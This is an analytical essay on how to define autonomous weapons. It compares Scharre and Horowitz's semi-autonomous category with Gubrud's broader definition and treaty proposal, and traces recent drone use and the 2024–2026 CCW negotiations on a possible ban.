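LOCAAS, a small American missile that the air force gave up in 2005, belongs with the Harpy. According to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer robots*, it would have searched 33 square miles by laser radar and chosen one of three warhead settings to suit the target it found. Its operators would have decided only on a type of target and a place.

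Even the Harpy's classification is open to dispute. Heather Roff reports in her Duck of Minerva post that it is still considered semi-autonomous because a human selected hostile radars as its target in advance. But if "hostile radars" counts as a selected target, almost any weapon with a target list is semi-autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz avoid this problem by requiring a specific target, and the 2023 directive now also rules out general classes of targets.

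Two weapons fit awkwardly into the paper's categories. An encapsulated torpedo mine waits in the sea for a ship to pass, then releases a torpedo that homes in on it. Russia and China had such a mine, the PMK-2, in service. Debates about autonomy usually leave mines out because they are simple and stay put, but Scharre and Horowitz accept that this one in effect selects and attacks targets by itself. The sensor fuzed weapon scatters smaller munitions, each with its own seeker, over a group of tanks. The paper counts it as semi-autonomous because a person must have found the group first, although nobody decides which munition hits which tank.

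The United States also had a loitering anti-ship missile in the 1980s, a version of the Tomahawk, which it withdrew in the 1990s. Scharre and Horowitz group that missile with the Harpy. They don't classify LRASM by name, and they give no search time or area at which a homing missile becomes a loitering one. Comparing the Harpy with the HARM works because the two weapons differ so much. A long-range missile that can find a ship from a rough position lies somewhere between them, and its crew could rely much more on the seeker without wasting the shot.

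In their conclusion they acknowledge that other features may matter as much as who selects the target. A fixed gun on a border is less risky than a weapon that roams, and the risk grows with the area a weapon patrols. There are fewer civilians under the sea than in a city. Weapons that attack objects raise different problems from weapons that attack people, and a malfunctioning bomber can do more damage than a malfunctioning machine gun. The directive's two definitions leave out most of these features.

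### Does selection happen at launch or at the final match?

Scharre and Horowitz argue that the person who fires a homing missile has already selected its target. Gubrud replies that something must still decide, near the end of the flight, whether the object in view is that target. These are different decisions, and a person who makes the first carefully can still kill the wrong people if the second is mistaken.

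An invented example shows how much each decision matters. Suppose a seeker has a 2% chance of wrongly matching any given civilian ship to its target. If nineteen such ships are in view and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or about 32%. The designers could bring this back down to about 2% by setting a stricter threshold that cuts the error to 0.1% per ship, but the missile would also miss more of its real targets.

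In practice the errors would probably not be independent. Fog affects every ship at once, and the seeker may misidentify ships of the same design in the same way, so the true figure could be well below 32%. The missile might also find its real target before examining all nineteen.

Still, the example partly supports both sides. The risk never falls to zero, and after launch only the missile can apply the threshold, as Gubrud says. But the same seeker is about sixteen times as likely to make a mistake among nineteen ships as with one, so a crew that fires on a recent position with little else nearby has controlled most of the risk, even though it takes no part in the final match.

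The stricter seeker also lets a navy search among nineteen ships at the risk it used to accept for one. If navies use better seekers this way, searches will widen without anyone having to change the definition, much as Gubrud predicts.

Horowitz has since described the end of a missile's flight in terms Gubrud could accept. In March 2026 he told Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that nobody supervises or controls a fire-and-forget missile after launch, and that the radar it destroys might be on top of a school. He calls this missile semi-autonomous. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), he had used the same example for the Harpy, which he considers arguably autonomous. Neither weapon's seeker would detect the school, but the semi-autonomous missile has the advantage that its crew had a particular radar in mind and could have checked where it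 stood.

### Is a definition wrong if it covers many existing weapons?

Scharre and Horowitz write that a definition of autonomous weapons that captures "wide swathes of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong". If a seeker makes a weapon autonomous, they argue, then autonomous weapons have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". They also argue that ICRAC, the scientists' group to which Gubrud belonged, proposed standards for human control that would ban weapons going back to the catapult if strictly applied.

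Gubrud answers that "the fuss is not about the past, it is about the future". He would exempt many old missiles from a ban, so a broad definition doesn't commit him to banning everything it covers.

Gubrud has the stronger argument here. Scharre and Horowitz assume that autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet, then treat their definition's agreement with that assumption as support for the definition. They also accept that dozens of countries have supervised autonomous defences, which they treat as an exception. The directive handles those defences much as Gubrud would handle old missiles, by calling them autonomous and exempting them from the senior review.

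But his broad definition puts the Wren, a HARM and a drone that hunts people in one class, so it does little to help an official decide which weapons need special scrutiny. The official would have to rely mostly on the list of exemptions, and the arguments about search area and human choice would start again over what belongs on that list.

### Intended use or capability?

Scharre and Horowitz insist on considering how a military means to use a weapon as well as its hardware. The same seeker can be used to attack one particular ship or to search a wide area for any ship, and only the user's plans distinguish the two. Gubrud wants to classify a weapon by what it does without human help. A military's plans can change quickly, and outsiders usually can't check them.

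The HARM comparison, however, is mostly about capability. The crew must choose a specific radar because of the missile's speed and range, which an engineer can measure. The two approaches largely agree about how much a person must decide when hardware limits the search. They disagree about weapons with long endurance and good target recognition, where only policy keeps the search narrow.

In a July 2026 analysis for Just Security, Noah Tan writes that Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can hunt together in swarms, although the operator reportedly still makes the final decision to attack. On Scharre and Horowitz's definition, this makes the Altius semi-autonomous. Gubrud would call it nearly autonomous, and would worry about how easily its owners could remove the operator's decision. The 2023 rule on weapons with an autonomous mode partly addresses his concern, but its reach depends on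 whether the Pentagon counts an ability its forces don't plan to use as a "mode".

Leaving the last step to a human may also achieve less than it seems to. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre recalls that Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 with humans "in the loop", partly because automation had left the operators without a proper understanding of the system. He expects that as machines take over more tasks, including choosing targets, people will be unable to supervise them effectively. Gubrud similarly worries about operators who merely approve what a machine proposes.

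Horowitz is less troubled. He told Schneider that the law of war and the Pentagon's rules on the use of force keep people involved in battlefield decisions, while the directive only governs how the military develops and fields weapons. In 2016 he had gone further about single munitions, writing that there is no significant ethical difference between an autonomous weapon, a semi-autonomous one and arguably even a bullet, since a person chooses to launch each of them. If he is right, Gubrud has less reason to fear munitions that escape the review, but the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous munitions is also a weaker basis for deciding which ones the Pentagon should review.

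### Recent drones

Several weapons that appeared after 2015 are easy to classify. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that in 2024 a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut. AI identified the targets, and the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area people had chosen, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The swarm is autonomous on either side's definition because the machines selected the victims within that area.

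The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, would be another case. Just Security reports that it can find, select and attack targets without an operator, but the description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, an interested party.

A Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the drone had an experimental AI targeting system and that operators had directed it towards a particular place. ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* states that the onboard computer, not a person, decided to hit the petrol station. But CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), citing the same report, says that the drone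 hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target. Poor navigation may therefore have contributed to the deaths, along with the choice of target. The wreckage can show that a drone carried a computer, but is weaker evidence of what its operators had told it to attack.

These drones support Scharre and Horowitz's case in one respect, because sending a weapon to an area is recognisably different from sending it after a target. They are also evidence against the idea that the arms race would stay almost entirely within the semi-autonomous category, where it was when Gubrud wrote.

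Many other drones are closer to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Some Ukrainian drones can finish an attack by themselves if jamming cuts their radio link in the last kilometre. In an earlier post for Just Security, Scharre wrote that unmanned vehicles that lose contact are semi-autonomous if they attack only fixed targets that a person has already selected. He contrasted this with letting them hunt for targets of opportunity.

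Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, mostly fits Scharre's first description. According to Tan, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal and could identify and prioritise targets by computer vision. Under the directive, a drone was semi-autonomous if it only ranked aircraft that its operator had chosen, but not if it switched to an aircraft that nobody had chosen. It isn't clear from Tan's account which happened.

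The hardest case is Tan's hypothetical tank formation, which scatters before the drone swarm arrives. Tan thinks hunting for the individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and a rough calculation supports him. At an assumed 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could travel up to 10 kilometres in the 20 minutes in his example, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres, almost four times the area LOCAAS was to search. The commander did select a specific group, but drones searching this whole area would operate much like the weapons Scharre and Horowitz call autonomous. A small search area and a short time limit would keep the attack closer to the commander's original decision.

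Horowitz now puts more weight on such differences of degree. In October 2026 he and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, wrote in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that autonomy is a spectrum, set by both technology and human choices. They think people should ask "How autonomous is it?" instead of whether a weapon is autonomous. That question suits the scattered tanks better than either label. But the Pentagon must still decide whether a given weapon needs the senior review, which requires a cut-off somewhere on the spectrum.

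## Gubrud's treaty proposal and the negotiations on a ban

A treaty on autonomous weapons has to define which weapons it bans, and the countries that make these weapons have to agree to the definition. If negotiators banned "fully autonomous" weapons but used the Pentagon's definitions, every missile that counts as semi-autonomous would stay legal. Gubrud believed in 2015 that the robotic arms race consisted almost entirely of semi-autonomous weapons, so such a ban would hardly affect it.

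The US Navy was then planning UCLASS, an unmanned jet for its aircraft carriers. Etopia News, the blog that published Gubrud's email on the subject, warned that the jet might be able to choose its own targets and still escape regulation if the Pentagon insisted on calling it semi-autonomous.

Gubrud blames both sides of the debate. In the email he counts Scharre and Horowitz among people who "don't want any effective arms control", but he gives no evidence there for this claim about their motives. He thinks some of his fellow campaigners treat killer robots as a future problem because they are "afraid to engage the complexities of the issue".

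The campaigners had a practical reason to look ahead, because countries give up a weapon more easily if they don't have it yet. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who worked with Gubrud on how to verify a ban, makes this argument in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). He writes that weapons which search a region for targets do not exist yet, apart from early models that may have been used in Libya and Ukraine, so armed forces would not have to give up anything they strongly depend on. This is hard to reconcile with the Harpy, which has hunted radars since the early 1990s, or with Gubrud's view of LRASM. A ban that covered those weapons would require armed forces to give up much more than Altmann suggests.

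### A broad definition with a list of exceptions

Gubrud expected opponents of a treaty to argue first that autonomous weapons cannot be defined, then that a ban cannot be verified, and finally that it is too late for one. He would answer the first objection by defining an autonomous weapon as any weapon that operates without further human intervention. Negotiators would then decide which classes of weapon to exempt, restrict or ban.

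The simplest way to spare existing weapons would be to exempt everything already in service, much as a gun law might exempt antiques. Gubrud prefers to describe each exempt class and set its limits, which would also make it harder to pass off a new weapon as a version of an old one. His scheme treats the main classes as follows:

- **Mines and coordinate-guided missiles.** The treaty could leave out landmines and missiles that steer themselves to a map position, because other treaties have dealt with them.
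- **Automated defences.** Countries could keep systems that shoot down incoming munitions, under human supervision and with a limited range. A system could destroy a shell, for instance, but not fire back at the gun by itself.
- **Nearly autonomous weapons.** An accountable operator would have to take a deliberate action each time a decision was needed to go ahead with an attack.
- **Hunter-killers.** The treaty would ban weapons such as LRASM and the cancelled LOCAAS outright. If negotiators did allow any, it should set strict limits on their numbers and abilities.

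The rule for nearly autonomous weapons would require the operator to make any choice between possible targets and to judge whether the sensor data really show the target selected earlier. LRASM makes that judgement by itself at the end of its flight. A working data link could let a person make it instead, so the planned C-3 version might in principle qualify as nearly autonomous if the navy used the link this way and an enemy didn't jam it.

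Gubrud adds that no autonomous system should seek "generic target classes", whether defined by appearance, behaviour or status in the war. This would rule out a drone sent to attack any tank, or anyone who behaves like a fighter. He also says an autonomous system should not rank targets according to the situation, for example by deciding that a missile launcher has become more urgent than a tank. He fears that machines with these abilities would evolve into robotic soldiers, lieutenants and generals, or, in civilian life, into police, judge, jury and executioner in one.

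Taken literally, this bar conflicts with one of Gubrud's exceptions. An automated defence looks for a generic class, incoming munitions, and may have to start with whichever will hit soonest. The treaty would need to exempt such defences from the bar as well, which Gubrud doesn't mention.

### Checking an attack afterwards

In his article, Gubrud suggests verifying human control with an encrypted record of each decision and the data behind it. He had worked out the idea two years earlier in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013). That paper starts from the problem that a change of software could make a weapon that only waits for a "Go" fully autonomous. Inspectors can't prove that no such software exists, and armed forces would not let them search for it. Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose checking attacks after they have happened.

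Suppose a soldier fires the gun of a remotely controlled vehicle. The control console records what the soldier saw, the commands, a video of the soldier's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the soldier and the responsible commander. Software then computes a hash of this record, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.

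A "glass box", so called because its design would be public, stores the hash with the time of the command and sends both to a similar box on the vehicle, which separately records when the gun fired. If a person at that console gave the order, the time of the command must be earlier than the time of firing.

The country keeps the full record, and an international organisation collects only the hashes during inspections. If an attack later looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record and computes the hash again. A mismatch would show that somebody had altered the record. Altmann suggests that the organisation wait months before asking, though probably not much more than a year, so that the record no longer helps an enemy. Inspectors could pick attacks at random, or look into those where a weapon reacted faster than a person could, or where a swarm split into more groups than its operators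 could plausibly control.

The hash protects a record only after it is made, and can't show that the scene in the video was real or that the soldier thought before pressing the button. An operator who approved everything the machine proposed would leave flawless records, although Gubrud does not regard such approval as meaningful control.

The 2013 paper tries to prevent this by requiring the commander to be able to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". If the information isn't good enough, the commander must hold fire. This standard would rule out many attacks that armed forces consider routine, including air-to-air shots in which a computer identifies a distant aircraft from radar data.

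The records also work best for weapons that stay in contact with their operators. Altmann proposes that a weapon that destroys itself in the attack send its data to the control station just beforehand, but LRASM may be out of contact by then. In that case, its record could show who launched it and which ship they meant to hit, but not how the missile chose the ship it hit.

Altmann acknowledges that rules for self-destroying weapons, and ways to detect cheating, need more research. A country could also keep unregistered weapons, which would have no glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann reply that militarily useful autonomous weapons would need large-scale testing, which is difficult to hide. They also point out that countries regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, such as the one on blinding lasers. This is somewhat reassuring, but a navy has more to lose if a rival cheats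 on anti-ship missiles than if it cheats on blinding lasers.

### Would countries give up their missiles?

A broad definition moves much of the dispute into the list of exceptions, as Gubrud accepts. He expects "bargaining and compromise", and writes that where negotiators draw the line is less important than that they draw it somewhere. His approach has an advantage over the directive, which lets a weapon's developer judge first whether it needs review. His treaty would cover a new weapon unless the parties had agreed to exempt its class.

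It is much less clear how Gubrud's proposed ban would treat ordinary homing missiles. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann suggested excluding heat-seeking missiles as merely "automatic". By 2015 Gubrud counted missiles that find their targets after launch as operationally autonomous, but he doesn't mention them in his list of exceptions. He concedes that nobody can plausibly propose to ban all existing autonomous weapons, so he would presumably exempt many of these missiles. But he gives no search time, area or level of target recognition at which a homing missile becomes a hunter-killer, and Scharre and Horowitz leave a similar gap.

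Gubrud's proposal has become harder to carry out since he made it. LRASM was then just entering production, and a ban could have stopped it before it reached the armed forces. The US Navy alone has now received 500, so a ban would mean either scrapping them or exempting weapons already in service, including the missile he most wanted to prohibit.

Gubrud's answer is mainly that everyone would benefit from avoiding an arms race. He also writes in his 2014 article that major powers will not seriously consider a ban without substantial pressure from civil society. These points leave open what a navy would get in return for giving up its missiles, and how it could be sure that its rivals had given up theirs. Inspectors can count missiles of a known type, but they would struggle to detect new target-recognition software inside an older missile.

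### Would other definitions cover an LRASM-type missile?

Other proposals set different limits. How these apply to a missile like LRASM often depends on whether the crew launches it against one identified ship or against any enemy warship in an area.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic worked together on a definition based on human control. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* defines fully autonomous weapons as systems that "would select and engage targets without meaningful human control". The word "would" still places them in the future, a habit Gubrud had criticised. Whether the definition covers LRASM depends on how much control good planning before launch provides, and people who agree on every fact about the missile could disagree about that.

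The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, has used a more mechanical test, under which a weapon functions autonomously when processing sensor data can automatically trigger force. This test covers LRASM on any mission, but it also covers mines and most homing missiles. A treaty would therefore still have to separate the weapons to ban from those to regulate, as in Gubrud's scheme.

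A group of government experts in the CCW worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts under this description if a person has set the parameters of the target. This version would apparently have covered LRASM even on a mission against one particular ship, although it allowed some types of weapon to be excluded later.

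By the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the draft had come to exclude attacks in which people determine the specific target or group of targets. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript made by speech recognition, records the objections. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. Germany mentioned concerns that leaving out "systems like fire-and-forget" would make the definition too narrow. Brazil wanted the exclusion to also depend on the moment and circumstances of the attack.

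Israel objected the next day, according to another United Nations transcript, arguing that a human has already made the critical judgement once people have determined the target. China said that weapons whose operators can't know in advance when they will go off have existed since the First World War, and that a test based on timing would cover many weapons that are not autonomous. Norway was willing to exclude weapons used against a convoy of tanks "moving down that road", but not those used against three known fighters in different parts of the battlefield.

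The group had a broad definition and spent its final week arguing over an exception, much as one might expect under Gubrud's scheme. The argument also resembled his dispute with Scharre and Horowitz over whether the important decision comes at launch or at the final match.

On 4 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put the group's understanding on record. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its purpose or main function. The exclusion applies to a group of targets that the people behind the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, but not if they only name a class and the system picks targets from it. The chair gave no limit on the time or distance between the decision and the strike.

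| Definition | LRASM sent after one identified ship | LRASM sent after any enemy warship |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 2015 | Covered, and banned | Covered, and banned |
| Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic | Depends on how much control planning gives | Probably covered if the area is large |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Covered | Covered |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Apparently covered | Covered |
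| CCW text, September 2026, as the chair explained it | Not covered | Covered |

On the chair's reading, the same missile can fall inside the definition for one mission and outside it for another. This is workable for rules on how armed forces use a weapon, but it is a poor basis for a ban on making or owning one, because an inspector who examines a missile in a depot can't tell what mission it will have. Gubrud wants to stop an arms race, so he needs rules about the weapons themselves.

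The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would keep the CCW definition but add stronger rules. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carries soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes, but a warship's status is much less likely to change.

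The ICRC would therefore allow LRASM to search for warships if its users obeyed the other rules. Gubrud would prohibit this because it is a search for a generic class of targets. The ICRC is mainly trying to protect civilians and people who can no longer fight, while Gubrud also worries about arms races and about crises in which such weapons make war more likely. A missile that reliably hits only warships would ease the ICRC's concern but leave much of Gubrud's unaddressed.

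### What human control would require

The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as flexible as the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". But under the draft, countries should also limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. They should prevent it from significantly changing its mission without human involvement, and ensure that someone can switch it off in time or that it can disable itself.

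A navy could probably meet the draft's conditions with LRASM through careful planning, if the missile can disable itself, but it could not meet Gubrud's, because he wants a person to judge what the sensors have found. The draft's approach suits long-range missiles better because it doesn't require contact with the missile late in the flight, but it allows the missile to attack without anyone checking the final match.

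Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to keep the ability to deactivate a system and the rule that only a human can change its target and mission parameters. It also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". Türkiye, by contrast, stated on 4 September that these terms create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

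### The decision of November 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus that day. Countries were still far apart at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each country to decide for itself how to exercise human control.

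In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to draft a new protocol to the CCW. Their proposal contained no specific prohibitions and would have built on the text agreed in September (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

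The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding.

Reuters reported in *Killer robots* that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. ABC News reported that activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

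All 128 parties to the CCW must agree to any new protocol, so any country can block rules that would restrict missiles it wants to keep. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that countries should be ready to start a separate process. That process might produce a stricter definition, but the countries whose weapons Gubrud most wanted to limit probably wouldn't take part.

### The article's influence

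There is little public evidence that "Killer Robots in Plato's Cave" influenced these talks. Gubrud's work on verification is easier to trace. Altmann credits him as co-author of the 2013 idea and reprints a diagram by Gubrud that was part of a 2014 presentation to the UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. But that work came before the article, as did the paper in which Scharre and Horowitz defended their category after their exchanges with Gubrud.

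The September text resembles Gubrud's approach in one respect, because it classifies weapons by what they can do. The resemblance is weak evidence that he influenced the text, since the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon has used the word "can" since 2012. The ICRC's working paper, which defends the CCW definition and calls for further prohibitions and restrictions, doesn't cite him.
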